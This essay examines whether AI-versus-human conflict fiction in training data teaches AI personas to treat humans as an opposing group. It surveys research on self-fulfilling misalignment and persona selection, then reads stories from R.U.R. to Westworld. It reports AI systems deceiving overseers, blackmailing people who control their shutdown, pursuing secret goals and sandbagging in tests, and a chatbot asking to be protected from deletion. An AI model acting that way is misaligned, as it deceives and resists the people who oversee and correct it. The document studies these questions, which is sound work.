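# Human-versus-machine conflict stories and how AI personas regard humans

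## The claim that models learn from stories how an AI regards humans

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are programs trained to predict text. The training text comes largely from the internet, so it includes a lot of writing about artificial intelligence, called AI discourse here: novels about robots, news reports, research papers, and forum arguments about whether machines will take over. Some of this writing consists of conflict stories, in which machines and humans are opposed groups and the machines are rebels, rulers or slaves who want their freedom. Some researchers suspect that a chatbot trained on these stories takes on part of the machines' role when it has to speak as "an AI".

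People tend to conflate the suspicion that text about badly behaved AIs makes models behave badly with the suspicion that text about conflict between machines and humans makes models regard humans as the opposing side. Evidence that models pick up bad behaviour may not show whether they also pick up a view of humans, and most of the published argument is about behaviour.

### How a text predictor comes to speak as someone

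Developers train a chatbot in stages. The longest by far is pretraining, in which an algorithm gives the model part of a document, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation slightly more probable. Even small models are trained on enormous amounts of text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 6.9 billion of these adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards, on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The result of pretraining is a base model, which will continue any document and has no settled character of its own.

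A language model can produce characters because much of the text it has to predict is by or about people. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, illustrate this with an office story. Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference, but David secretly wants the same job and writes her a lukewarm one. To continue the story plausibly, a model needs some representation of what Linda believes and what David wants. The same is true of a politician's speech or an argument on a web forum. Marks and his co-authors, who work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, use "persona" for any character a model can produce this way. A persona has traits and aims, and can have loyalties.

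Many developers then add midtraining, a shorter stage that uses selected or specially written text. *A Survey on LLM Mid-training* (2025) describes it as a bridge between the stages before and after it, useful for strengthening particular skills such as mathematics and coding. Tice and colleagues used another 50 billion tokens in this stage. A developer who wants a model to learn from different stories about AIs can add them during midtraining, without retraining the model from scratch.

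Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers format the conversation as a script, with lines for a human and lines for a character named the Assistant, and the model writes the Assistant's lines. Even a base model can do this to some extent. Marks and colleagues mention an early method in which researchers placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question and let the model continue the pattern. Post-training changes the model itself, so that the replies its developers prefer become more probable. Tice and colleagues used 2.15 million example conversations for this, followed by 270,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer.

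According to Marks and colleagues, someone who chats with Claude is talking mainly to this Assistant, a character that post-training selected from those the model learned in pretraining and then refined. One of the first things the model learns about the Assistant is that it is an AI. The stories could then influence the character, since the model has already seen plenty of material about what AIs are like.

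Training a model on descriptions of a persona can be enough to change how that persona behaves. In a 2023 experiment described by Marks and colleagues, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although no training example had shown Pangolin doing so. The experiment doesn't establish whether the statement "AIs resent humans" would have a similar effect, since a language is far simpler to pick up than an attitude.

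### Us and them

Psychologists call the people someone counts as "us" her in-group and the people she counts as "them" her out-group. A football supporter on a crowded train might notice two strangers, one in her own club's scarf and one in a rival's. Before either has done anything, she sorts them into these groups. She is readier to start a conversation with the fellow supporter, and if the rival bumps into her, she is quicker to put it down to bad manners. She can do this without disliking the rival, and she may well be polite to both.

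It isn't always obvious whether a chatbot's persona belongs with humans or with machines. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies", treating humans as its own group. Marks and colleagues attribute this to the many human personas in the pretraining text, which sometimes lead the model to write the Assistant as if it were literally a person. Conflict stories would instead push the model towards using "we" to mean machines.

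If a model does learn something from conflict stories, it might learn to behave like a villain, lying to the crew and resisting shutdown like HAL 9000, the ship's computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It might instead learn a grievance, the idea that humans have wronged machines and owe them something. Marks and colleagues argue that if a model portrays the Assistant as human-like and as having to do menial work it never consented to, it may also portray the Assistant as resentful towards its developer or humanity as a whole, which could lead to sabotage. Or the model might learn only to see humans as "them", without any plan or grievance.

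Bad behavior and an us-versus-them view of humans can occur separately. An AI can cheat on a programming test to get a high score without its view of humans playing any part. An assistant could also write "you humans" in every reply and judge a person's mistakes more harshly than another AI's without breaking any rules.

Most of the experiments in this debate measure conduct. Tice and colleagues, who ran the first controlled test of whether AI discourse in pretraining affects later behaviour, used a chatbot to help write 4,174 questions. Each describes a situation and offers two actions, on topics such as deception, power seeking and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). In one question, the model must design its own successor and can make it follow either the developers' specification or, secretly, the model's own values. The secret option is what a fictional villain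 would choose, but choosing it does not show whether the model sees humans as an out-group, because a model could deceive people without being hostile to them. The researchers also gave their models a personality questionnaire, but it covers individual traits rather than attitudes to groups. Researchers probably favour measuring conduct because it is what developers fear and because two-option questions are easy to score.

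### Four links, any of which can fail

For stories to shape how a chatbot regards humans, four things have to be true together.

1. The stories divide humans from machines. A tale about one faulty computer and one unlucky crew could teach a model about faulty computers and nothing about two opposed peoples.
2. The stories are common in training text. If helpful robots and dull software manuals outnumber them heavily, their pull may be slight.
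3. A model speaking as "an AI" draws on them. It might draw on human characters instead, such as patient teachers or good librarians.
4. The effect survives post-training and shows in conduct. Here conduct includes how a model talks about people and whom it favours, as well as outright misbehaviour.

Marks and colleagues describe a test in which Claude Opus 4 was given the opening words of its hidden reasoning, which said that it must not reveal its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues consider it extremely implausible that anything in post-training had rewarded such a goal. So the model does draw on AI lore when it has to invent a scheming AI. But the supplied words had already implied that it was scheming, so the result is weak evidence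 about what it does unprompted. It is weaker still as evidence about how the model regards humans as a group, since the paperclip maker in the thought experiment harms humans because they are in the way, not out of ill will.

### Turner's essay and the replies to it

Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, gave the hypothesis its current form in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, published in March 2025. Researchers call an AI system's conduct "misaligned" when it goes against what the system's developers and users intend, such as deceiving them or resisting shutdown. Turner claimed that a model becomes more likely to adopt bad goals if it learns to predict blog posts about how powerful models will probably have bad goals. The misalignment is called self-fulfilling because predictions of it would help to cause it.

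He proposed research in steps, each worth taking only if the previous one gave a positive signal: build a dataset and measure existing models with it, compare remedies at small scale, then have an AI company try them at large scale. The remedies under discussion included leaving such texts out of the training data, adding more texts about well-behaved AIs, and conditional pretraining, in which developers label texts about AIs as good or bad examples so that the model learns about the villains without imitating them. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* explains that labels are attractive because a filter has to catch roughly 90% of the problem texts to work, whereas a model that has learned what a "bad" story looks like may recognise unlabelled ones.

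Turner told the journalist at Transformer that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was likely real. He was struck by how closely models' misbehaviour matches what people had predicted online years earlier. He acknowledged that the predictions might just have been right, or that researchers might find only the behaviours they look for. A third possibility is that the predictions helped produce the behaviour.

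Replies to the essay object to different parts of the idea, and some do not object to it at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who leads the AI Futures Project, agreed with Turner on the substance but worried that readers would conclude that nobody should write about dangerous AI, when the problem should be addressed in how models are trained. Turner first declined to add a disclaimer saying so, then added one. Another commenter, Martin Randall, argued that writing about misaligned AIs could only have been a mistake in a peculiar world where human text is safe to train on except for the part about misaligned AIs. Even in that world, advice not to write about them would come too late, since *2001* has been out for decades. This is a sensible point about policy, but it has no bearing on whether models learn anything from such stories.

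Raemon, another member of the forum, doubted that the effect would matter for long. Raemon argued that a sufficiently capable AI would discover deception for itself even if its early training data had been filtered, and that AIs will need to understand how alignment fails if they are to help align their successors. Turner replied that he had never proposed keeping deception a secret. He said a model can contain the information that deception exists without being trained on thousands of documents that strengthen its habit of deceiving when it speaks as an AI. Raemon granted that near-term models would probably be affected, but did not think deception by AIs less intelligent than humans mattered very much.

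Bronson Schoen challenged the evidence Turner had cited, a study that traced a model's output back to the training documents that influenced it most. The output was about an AI that preferred to remain functional, and the most influential document was a script featuring HAL 9000. Schoen pointed out that Turner had omitted the second most influential document, a passage about an exhausted man, dying of thirst, facing a snake. If a model can learn self-preservation from any story about a frightened human, removing HAL will not remove self-preservation. This seems a strong objection to the claim that models learn the villain's conduct from stories about AI. It has much less force against the claim that models learn to see humans as "them", because a story about a man and a snake doesn't show how machines regard people. A model would have to learn that from somewhere else, and stories about machines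 are the obvious source.

A commenter named Max H disliked Turner's word "evil" because it suggests spite, whereas a powerful AI might do terrible harm while carrying out plans that are indifferent to human welfare. This is the same distinction as before, that an AI can be dangerous to humans without being hostile to them.

Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, later published a fuller case for not worrying. It had a stake in the question because it had published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which an AI deceives its makers, and critics had told it that such scenarios might cause what they describe. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues mainly from post-training, which the organisation thinks matters much more than pretraining for what a model values. Claude acts like the helpful assistant its developers trained, not like the Terminator,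 and it even seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal welfare, which most internet writers and most fictional robots do not. The organisation expects post-training to matter even more as companies spend more of their computing power on training models to solve problems, though it admits that no formal argument ties a stage's share of computing power to its share of a model's values. It also argues that its own scenario is only one more story among many, "a drop in the ocean".

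This argument is persuasive about ordinary chats, but a reader's comment under the essay points out that a model may fall back on characters it learned earlier when a situation is unlike anything in post-training. Tice and colleagues also found that models trained on different pretraining text still differed after identical post-training. The comparison with the Terminator shows only that assistants don't act like villains. An assistant can always be courteous and still sort the world into AIs and humans, as the supporter on the train sorts people by their scarves.

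### Amodei's warning about science fiction

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, names science fiction as a risk. He writes that models train on many stories about AIs that rebel against humanity, and that this could shape their expectations about their own behaviour "in a way that causes them to rebel against humanity".

The sentence comes in a list of ways a model might go wrong without any calculated bid for power. The list also includes a model deciding that humans deserve to die for what they have done to animals, or concluding that it is in a video game whose aim is to defeat all the other players. Amodei later suggests that even a hunger for power could come from fiction, as a personality, just as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything the mastermind is trying to achieve. He presents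 all of these as possibilities, and rejects the view that first principles show disaster to be inevitable or even probable. He also reports that Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who controlled its shutdown in a laboratory test, but he does not blame fiction for it in that passage. Anthropic published its explanation of the blackmail in May 2026.

Amodei's statement comes nearest, among those from this period, to the claim about groups, because rebelling "against humanity" presupposes two sides. He cites no experiment to support it, and he still predicts an act, rebellion, rather than a way of regarding humans. His remedy is to shape the AI's character. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, which describes what a good AI would be like, and Amodei compares this training to a child forming an identity by imitating the virtues of heroes in books.

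## How uprising and liberation stories divide humans from machines

Most conflict stories are either uprising stories or liberation stories. In an uprising story, machines attack or overthrow humans. In a liberation story, humans have wronged the machines, and the writer treats the machines' attempt to free themselves as just. The two types share most of their plot and owe a great deal to the Czech play that introduced the word "robot".

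### The revolt in *R.U.R.*

Karel Čapek wrote *R.U.R.* in 1920. It opened in Prague early the next year and in New York in 1922, according to Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. "Robot" comes from *robota*, the Czech word for statute labour, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Robots* treats this as clear evidence that Čapek meant to comment on slavery, class, race and social revolution. In the play, a factory makes robots from an artificial living substance, not metal, and the best of them pass for people. For the first English version, Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), the translator Paul Selver merged two robot characters into one and softened the ending, according to Seton Hill University's *RUR*.

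The English version opens in the office of Harry Domin, who manages the factory on a remote island. A placard on his wall advertises robots as the cheapest labour. Domin tells a visitor, Helena Glory, that the inventor left out whatever did not help a worker to work, such as feeling happy or playing the piano. A robot costs 150 dollars, down from 10,000 fifteen years earlier, and replaces two and a half workmen. Helena has come on behalf of the Humanity League to free the robots, but they show no wish for freedom. When Domin offers to have his typist, Sulla, cut open to prove she is a robot, Sulla does not object. Now and then a robot throws down whatever it is holding and gnashes its teeth. The managers call this "Robot's Cramp" and send the robot to the stamping mill, which grinds it up. Helena suspects the cramp is a kind of revolt.

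Ten years later, American workers have risen against the robots and smashed them, governments have turned robots into soldiers, and humans have stopped having children. Dr Gall, the factory's head of physiology, has secretly made a few hundred robots more like people. Helena asked him to, hoping that robots who were a little more human could not hate humans. One of them, Radius, works in the library, where Helena placed him so that he could read everything. He smashes some statues and refuses to work. When Helena asks why he hates humans, he answers that they are weaker and less skilful than robots and do nothing but talk and give orders. He says he wants no master, then that he wants to be "master over people". He resents that a useless group commands a capable one, and doesn't complain of pain or long hours.

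Then the mail boat arrives exactly on time, carrying only leaflets. An international organisation of robots has written them to proclaim man "our enemy, and an outlaw in the universe". It calls humans parasites and orders robots everywhere to kill all of them, including women, but to spare the factories, railways and mines, and then return to work. Domin reads the leaflet aloud and asks who taught the robots these phrases.

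The robots surround the house. The managers electrify the garden railing, killing several robots. They also agree to offer the robots the secret formula for making more robots in exchange for their own lives, but then learn that Helena burned it that morning because she wanted the factory to close. Busman, the business manager, goes out with half a billion in banknotes and cheques to buy everyone's safety and dies on the electrified railing. The robots break in and kill the rest.

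The robots spare one man, Alquist, the company's builder, who had refused to shoot at them. When two robots drag him in, another objects to letting him live: "He is a man!" Radius answers that Alquist works with his hands, as robots do, and orders him to build for them. The objector is following the leaflet, which condemns people for being human. Radius briefly judges by labour instead, which fits his earlier complaint that humans only talk. His mercy is limited, since Alquist becomes a servant.

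A year later the robots are wearing out and cannot make new ones. They beg Alquist to rediscover the formula, and he asks why they destroyed mankind. Radius replies that anyone who would be a human being must slaughter and dominate, and tells him to read history. Radius, who worked in a library, has learned his conduct from the record of what people do to each other. Bronson Schoen made a similar point when he objected to Turner that a model can pick up dangerous habits from stories about humans. But Radius both copies human conduct and treats humans as an enemy, and both lessons can come from the same books.

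### The parts that later writers reuse

Four elements of Čapek's plot recur in most later conflict stories: group labels, collective guilt, a fight that only one side can survive, and a character who sides with the other group.

In a Gresham College lecture, Endersby (2022) describes robots as figures that writers invent to embody particular features of human nature, usually by removing some human weakness. Robots are therefore defined by comparison with humans from the start. Čapek also shows that people can manufacture group hatred, a point later writers often drop. After the revolt begins, Domin plans to replace the universal robots with "National Robots", whose colour and language would differ from country to country. He expects that, with a little encouragement, each robot would hate every robot with a different factory mark, and humanity would be safe.

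The leaflet treats guilt as collective, so a nurse in Madrid is as guilty as a shareholder. The people in the besieged house instead blame particular people or groups for what they did. Hallemeier, who trains the robots, blames the robots. Alquist blames the managers, including himself, for acting selfishly, and Gall blames himself for altering the robots. Busman blames the customers, because the factory makes as many robots as they demand.

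The fight to the death depends on the two sides being unable to make a deal. In *R.U.R.* a deal would have suited everyone, since the humans wanted to leave and the robots needed the formula. The robots who wrote the leaflet wrongly believed that only one side could live, and the robots doom themselves by killing the humans.

Alquist's survival shows that even the robots have more than one way to decide who belongs with them. Writers have since used characters who cross between the two sides as traitors, converts or protectors, and these characters greatly affect what a story implies about groups. Without them, the reader has no evidence that anything about a person matters except which side she was born on.

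### Uprising stories, from Butler to *The Matrix*

The earliest of these works is *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter the novelist Samuel Butler wrote to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, more than half a century before Čapek. It describes machines as a race that would succeed humans as rulers of the earth. Butler gave the machines no grievance. They would have no envy or greed, and would treat people as people treat horses and dogs, on the whole with great kindness. He also wrote that the interests of the two races were inseparable, because machines needed humans to build and repair them. But he still called on humans to declare "war to the death" against every machine, because he thought humans were already becoming their slaves.

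Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* reprints the letter, but its introduction says Butler thought "hostile creatures" would succeed mankind. This is nearly the opposite of what he wrote. It is the reading one would expect from someone who had seen many uprising films, and a model that read only the introduction would learn the usual uprising story, dated to 1863. The page also mentions that people think the letter inspired the "Butlerian Jihad", the war against machines in the backstory of Frank Herbert's *Dune*.

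HAL 9000, in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), fits the pattern badly. HAL discovers that two astronauts mean to disconnect him, and kills one of them along with three hibernating crew members. The conflict is between one computer and one crew, and HAL doesn't represent a wider group of machines. He comes closest to treating humans and machines as groups when he blames his own mistaken prediction on "human error" and cites the perfect record of the 9000 series. Popular Science's *Rise, O Machines* describes him as intelligent property that realises its owners can switch it off, and on that reading his response is as human as it is robotic. A model would learn little from HAL about humans as a group, because he has no opinion of anyone outside the ship.

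Unlike HAL, Skynet in *The Terminator* (1984) turns against humanity as a whole. A soldier from the future explains that Skynet, an American defence computer, came to see all people as a threat, "not just the ones on the other side", and decided to exterminate them. Its makers had divided the world into Americans and their enemies, but Skynet treated both groups as its enemy. In the sequel, *Terminator 2* (1991), a machine changes sides after the human resistance captures and reprograms it, and it protects a boy and grows fond of him. Skynet has no lines in either film, so viewers learn the machines' point of view only from the humans fighting them.

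In *The Matrix* (1999), the machines speak for themselves. Agent Smith, a program that polices a simulated world, tells a captured rebel that humans multiply and use up everything around them like a virus. He argues this about the whole species, and well enough that people still quote him. Morpheus, the rebel leader, admits that nobody knows who struck first, "us or them", but he knows that humans darkened the sky. Cypher, one of the rebels, betrays his friends in return for a comfortable life in the simulation. *The Animatrix*, a set of short films released in 2003, shows how the war began, which makes the uprising look much more like a liberation gone wrong. A robot goes on trial for killing the owner who wanted to scrap it, mobs attack robots in the streets, and humans bomb the peaceful state founded by the surviving robots.

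Literary Hub's *It's Been 100 Years and the Robots Still Haven't Taken Over* treats *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and the Cylons of *Battlestar Galactica* as examples of one recurring plot, in which a master race of robots sets out to destroy humanity. The summary is fair but leaves out the grievances and the defectors. One-sentence summaries of films are most likely to omit these parts, and a language model is trained on many more sentences about *The Terminator* than copies of its script.

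### The same revolt with the sympathy reversed

The science fiction writer Ann Leckie thinks the AI uprising plot is a liberation plot told from the wrong side. She describes the standard AI takeover as a slave revolt in which slaves who defend their lives, or who want to be treated as thinking beings, become immensely strong villains whom the heroes must stop. The novelist Martha Wells quoted this passage in a speech, and Freethought Blogs' *You've all read the Murderbot series, I presume?* (2024) reproduces the passage.

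Kanta Dihal, a scholar of how people imagine AI, develops this argument more fully in *Enslaved Minds*, a chapter of the 2020 book *AI Narratives*. She says that people who have achieved a life of ease did so by handing their work to an exploited underclass. Machines seem to offer a way out, and those that only supply muscle power raise no special problem. But human slaves were right to rebel, and a machine with a mind might be justified for the same reason. Dihal traces the argument through *R.U.R.*, *Blade Runner* and Jo Walton's Thessaly novels. She concludes that stories of AI uprisings repeat much older accounts of "intelligent people being used as tools" and are not about the technology. Leah Henrickson quotes this conclusion in a review available as Resenha Crítica's *AI Narratives*. Čapek would probably have agreed with it. When London critics made too much of the robots, he replied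 that he had been much more interested in men, as Seton Hill University records.

Dihal's reading is persuasive about what the stories mean to people, but a language model may learn something different from them. A human reader can see that the robots stand for workers or slaves. But the text attributes the grievances to robots, so a model that learns to predict what an AI character says will learn that such characters talk about chains and masters, whatever the author meant. Models are also trained on literary criticism, so they can probably explain the allegory when someone asks. It is unclear whether that keeps them from using the stories as a guide to what AIs are like.

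In *Blade Runner* (1982), a corporation makes replicants, artificial people who are stronger than humans, to serve as soldiers, labourers and sexual slaves in space colonies. Police call it "retirement" when they kill one that escapes. *Blade Runner, Murderbot, and the Monstrous Machines of Corporate Capitalism* (2023) notes that the film portrays the replicants as more human than its real humans. Their leader, Roy Batty, has as good a reason to hate humans as any character in this tradition, and he murders the head of the corporation. But when he has only minutes to live, he saves the life of the policeman who has come to kill him.

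"The Measure of a Man", a 1989 episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, tells a liberation story without a revolt. A scientist wants to take apart Data, the starship's android officer, to learn how to build more like him. Data refuses and resigns, and a judge must decide whether he is Starfleet's property. Captain Picard argues that thousands of Datas with no say over their lives would be a race of slaves. The judge rules that Data may choose for himself. Afterwards, Data offers to help the scientist once the research is safer, and he comforts the colleague whom the judge had forced to argue against him. Some humans threatened his freedom but others defended it, so he has no reason to blame humans as a group.

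The film and television versions of *Westworld* share a setting but direct the audience's sympathy to opposite sides. In Michael Crichton's 1973 film, robots in a theme park malfunction and kill the guests. In the television series that began in 2016, guests rape and murder robots who cannot consent and whose memories the park erases. Robohub's *The new Westworld* argues that the series portrays many of these guests as sadistic and does not invite viewers to excuse them on the grounds that their victims are robots. At the end of the first season, the robot Dolores declares that the world belongs to "us" and not to "them", then shoots into a crowd at a party without regard to whether the people there had ever hurt a robot.

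The video game *Detroit: Become Human* (2018) is set in a near-future city where androids ride in a separate part of the bus, and some break free of their programming after their owners mistreat them. The player decides whether their leader, Markus, marches peacefully or takes up arms, and whether Connor, an android who hunts runaways for the police, changes sides. The androids' grievance is the same in every ending, but in some endings humans and androids begin to negotiate, and in others one side crushes the other.

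### What a machine could learn from each type

Uprising stories usually condemn the machine. The audience follows the frightened, outnumbered humans and is relieved when the machine loses. Someone who wanted an AI to behave well could use Skynet as an example of what to avoid, and a model with even a rough concept of good conduct would classify Skynet's actions as bad. But condemning those actions leaves the division between humans and machines in place, and in some ways strengthens it, because a viewer who hopes humanity wins has accepted that humans and machines are on opposing sides.

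Liberation stories are harder to dismiss because the audience sympathizes with characters like Batty and Dolores, who are brave, articulate and badly wronged. Training a model to play an honest character who cares about fairness would steer it away from imitating the Terminator more than from imitating an android who says, truthfully within the story, that humans built her to suffer and that she owes them nothing. The sympathetic stories may therefore pass on more of the us-versus-them view than the frightening ones, although they look more humane.

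Not every liberation story would teach hostility toward humans. Data wins his case because a human argues it, and he ends the episode with the same friends. The stories that would teach hostility are those in which guilt spreads from the people who did the harm to everyone who resembles them, as when Dolores fires into the crowd.

The philosopher and computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2015), in *Clones should not be slaves*, objects to using these stories as a guide to machines. She argues that *R.U.R.* and *Blade Runner* are about modified clones, which she would not call robots. She thinks people will own whatever they manufacture, so they should not manufacture anything that could be wronged by being owned. If she is right, the replicants' grievance is real but belongs to a kind of being that nobody has to build, and a language model that spoke as a wronged replicant would be claiming a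 grievance that was not its own.

Science fiction does not keep humans and machines neatly apart, even within a sentence. In *Estranged Predictions*, Liu, Dubossarsky and Ahnert (2025) hid words such as "human" and "machine" in 336 works of science fiction and 700 of general fiction, then had an older language model, RoBERTa, guess the missing words. RoBERTa replaced "machine" with a word for a human 16.1% of the time in science fiction and 11.6% in general fiction. Replacements in the other direction were rare, at 2.4% and 0.8%. The most common human substitutes in science fiction were plain words like "man", "people" and "woman", while those in general fiction tended to be jobs like "driver" and "pilot".

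The result is somewhat relevant to how the stories portray humans. Writers put machines where a sentence would normally have a person, which they must do before a machine can hold a grudge or belong to a side. The result doesn't show hostility, because a sentence about a robot's friend would count the same as one about a robot's victim. The researchers also measured how one model completed sentences, and a model trained on a lot of ordinary English will predict people in most of them.

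Real AI failures seldom set humans against machines. In the last chapter of *AI Narratives* (also summarised in Resenha Crítica), Gabriel Recchia contrasts the rebellions shown in films with a system that has to keep a pancake off the floor and learns to throw it as high as it can. The system does what its instructions reward, and its behaviour doesn't depend on any opinion of humans. Recchia regrets that so few screenwriters use such failures.

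### Stories in which the machines are on nobody's side, or on everyone's

Isaac Asimov grew tired of stories about robots that turned on their makers. He called the fear of such robots the "Frankenstein complex" and argued that engineers would build safeguards into robots, just as people put hilts on knives and banisters on stairs. His own safeguards were the Three Laws: a robot may not injure a human or let one come to harm, must obey humans unless that would break the first law, and must protect itself unless that would break either of the others. Most of his robot stories are puzzles about these laws, and hardly any of his robots hate anyone.

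The loyal robots are still a separate and subordinate group, though. Everything Is Horrible's *Revolt Against the Robot Revolution* compares the robot nursemaid in Asimov's "Robbie" (1940) to the stereotype of the loyal Black servant, which *Gone with the Wind* had just made popular again. *Five SF Precursors to Murderbot* (2020) similarly criticizes a whole generation of writers for imagining cheerful servants with many of the properties of a person and none of the rights. Blum's *Robots, Slaves, and the Paradox of the Human Condition* (2016) uses Asimov's robots to study the boundary of humanity from the outside. Since slavery denies humanity to slaves, Blum asks what exactly it denies them. Asimov seems to have seen the problem. In "...That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), two robots have to work out which humans most deserve obedience, and conclude that they themselves do. The laws of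 robotics protect humans, so their effect depends on who counts as human. A model that learned its role from the loyal robots might be unfailingly kind to humans and still regard them as a separate group.

In the Culture novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks, which began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987, humans and machines are hardly divided. Vastly intelligent machines called Minds run a rich, peaceful society in which humans and smaller machines, called drones, are equal citizens. They bicker and become friends, and neither humans nor machines are property. Most people in these books think of "us" as a civilisation that includes both. The war in *Consider Phlebas* is between the Culture and a religious biological species. The main character, a shape-changer called Horza, fights for that species because he detests the Culture's machines. Banks treats his hatred as a sad mistake.

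Many of Japan's best-loved robots live with humans as friends or family. Osamu Tezuka's Astro Boy, who first appeared in 1951 and got his own series the next year, is a robot child whose maker built him to replace a dead son and then got rid of him. A kinder scientist takes him in, and he spends most of his adventures protecting people. Doraemon, a robot cat from the future, lives with a schoolboy's family and mostly helps him out of trouble. Tezuka also wrote about robots who rebel against cruel treatment, and Astro Boy joins them in one of those stories, so a simple contrast between a peaceful Japan and a fearful West would be wrong. But Cave and Dihal (2023), in *Imagining AI*, have good reason to complain that Hollywood's stories dominate how the English-speaking world and others perceive AI, when other cultures have long pictured intelligent machines differently.

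Wells's Murderbot, the narrator of *All Systems Red* (2017) and its sequels, is a security unit owned by a company. It has disabled the part that forces it to obey, but it watches television serials instead of going on a rampage. It constantly grumbles about humans, yet risks its life for the few it has come to like. Wells has said she was writing about slavery and personhood, so the books belong partly to the liberation tradition. *Blade Runner, Murderbot, and the Monstrous Machines of Corporate Capitalism* argues that she nevertheless discards the opposition between human and machine and looks at how capitalism determines who counts as a person. Murderbot's enemies are mostly companies, which also exploit humans.

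A model could learn from any of these works that an AI can have a character without taking a side between humans and machines. The training text determines how often the model encounters them compared with stories about Skynet and similar AIs.

### Two sides in non-fiction

Non-fiction about AI also divides humans from machines, often without a villain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers to warn of an AI takeover, argued in *Time* magazine in March 2023 that governments should shut down the development of the most powerful systems. He compared humanity facing a hostile superhuman intelligence to *Australopithecus*, a small-brained relative of early humans, trying to fight *Homo sapiens*. He also wrote that the AI would neither love people nor hate them, and would kill them because it had another use for their atoms. The AI has no grievance in this account, but there are still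 two sides and a fight that one of them must lose. Comparing them to two species helps set humans and AI apart, as the word "robot" does in fiction.

Commentary about replacement is more often cheerful. *Will AI Remember the Days of Slavery?* (Mudede, 2024) begins with "Clear", a 1983 dance track by the Detroit duo Cybotron that celebrates machines erasing mankind to make way for a brand-new day. In late 2024, Artisan, a start-up that sells software for sales teams, put up billboards in San Francisco that read "Stop Hiring Humans" and advertised AI workers who wouldn't complain about work-life balance. The billboards express no hatred, but they use "humans" as the name for a group of inferior employees. The robots Domin sells in *R.U.R.* also start out as uncomplaining workers, but they later revolt.

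Campaigners for AI rights have turned the liberation story into a political programme. A Texas businessman and a chatbot named Maya founded the United Foundation of AI Rights, and in August 2025 the *Guardian* quoted Maya's account of its aims, which included protecting "beings like me" from deletion, denial and forced obedience. The group does not claim that every AI is conscious, and says it stands guard in case one is. Although that position on consciousness is cautious, the phrase "beings like me" places the chatbot in an in-group of machines and implies that humans are the ones deleting them.

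Bryson's work is an example of how such a division can spread even from an argument meant to prevent it. Her chapter "Robots Should Be Slaves" argues that people should avoid building machines that can be wronged, so that no machine ever has a grievance. She says in her 2015 post that people who have read past the title already know this. The title alone sounds like something Domin would say, and it is probably the part most people repeat.

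## How common hostile machines are in fiction, news and training text

Machines mostly make bad decisions in the science fiction that researchers have scored, while most news about AI is neutral or favourable. The most detailed figure for training text, 9.3%, covers nearly everything that discusses AI, including research papers and company news. Nobody designed these counts to find conflict stories. An article can be gloomy about AI, or a robot in a novel can do something terrible, without humans and machines being on opposite sides.

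*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, says there is still relatively little large-scale research on AI discourse, partly because AI has only recently had much public attention.

### Fiction

Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and identified four hopes about AI, each paired with a fear. People hope to live much longer but fear losing their identity in the process, hope for a life free of work but fear becoming redundant, and hope that machines will fulfil their desires but fear that humans will then have no use for each other. The fourth pair, the one relevant to conflict stories, is the hope that AI will give people power over others ("dominance") and the fear that it will turn against them ("uprising").

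The four fears, including uprising, show the range of what people imagine, not the share of frightening stories about each. A single work can also involve several of them. *R.U.R.* covers at least three, since the robots free people from work, then take their jobs, then kill them.

In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom about the eight hopes and fears. Of these, 44% had come across the uprising idea in the media or in conversation, fewer than had heard that AI would replace people (55%) or make life easier (53%). But the survey described an uprising mildly, as "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us." Respondents could have met that idea in coverage without hostile machines, such as a positive article about chess, although the wording still contrasts computers with a human "us".

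In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) come closest to scoring the behavior of fictional machines. They wanted test questions for robots, so they asked a language model to list science fiction in which an AI or robot makes an ethical or unethical decision. The list had 824 works, including films, television series, novels and 95 scientific books. For each work, the model recalled the machine's decisions, described the situation and what the machine did, and generated alternative actions. This produced 9,056 questions. People then judged the answers to a small sample. The fictional machines' actions matched the judges' preferences only 21.2% of the time. The answers of a real language model, given the same situations and no special instructions, matched them 79.4% of the time.

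The four-in-five figure rests on about fifty decisions at most, because the judges labelled 264 answers to 51 questions and each question has only one original decision. Those decisions come from works that the model listed because a machine faced an ethical choice in them, so stories in which robots only do routine work would have been left out. The score also doesn't separate hostile decisions from merely bad ones. The figure therefore doesn't show that four in five fictional robots are villains.

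The researchers relied on the model's memory rather than the books and films themselves, and they acknowledge that it made mistakes. In the question about *The Terminator*, Skynet is about to launch its missiles because it has concluded that its creators endanger global stability, and it declares that it feels no malice. In the film, Skynet strikes because it sees humans as a threat to itself. The model replaced this hostile motive with the indifferent one common in essays about AI risk. This is only one example, but it suggests that what a model retains of a story can differ from the original on whether the machine is hostile. For the same reason, a list drawn from a model's memory may be a better guide than a library catalogue to what models take from fiction.

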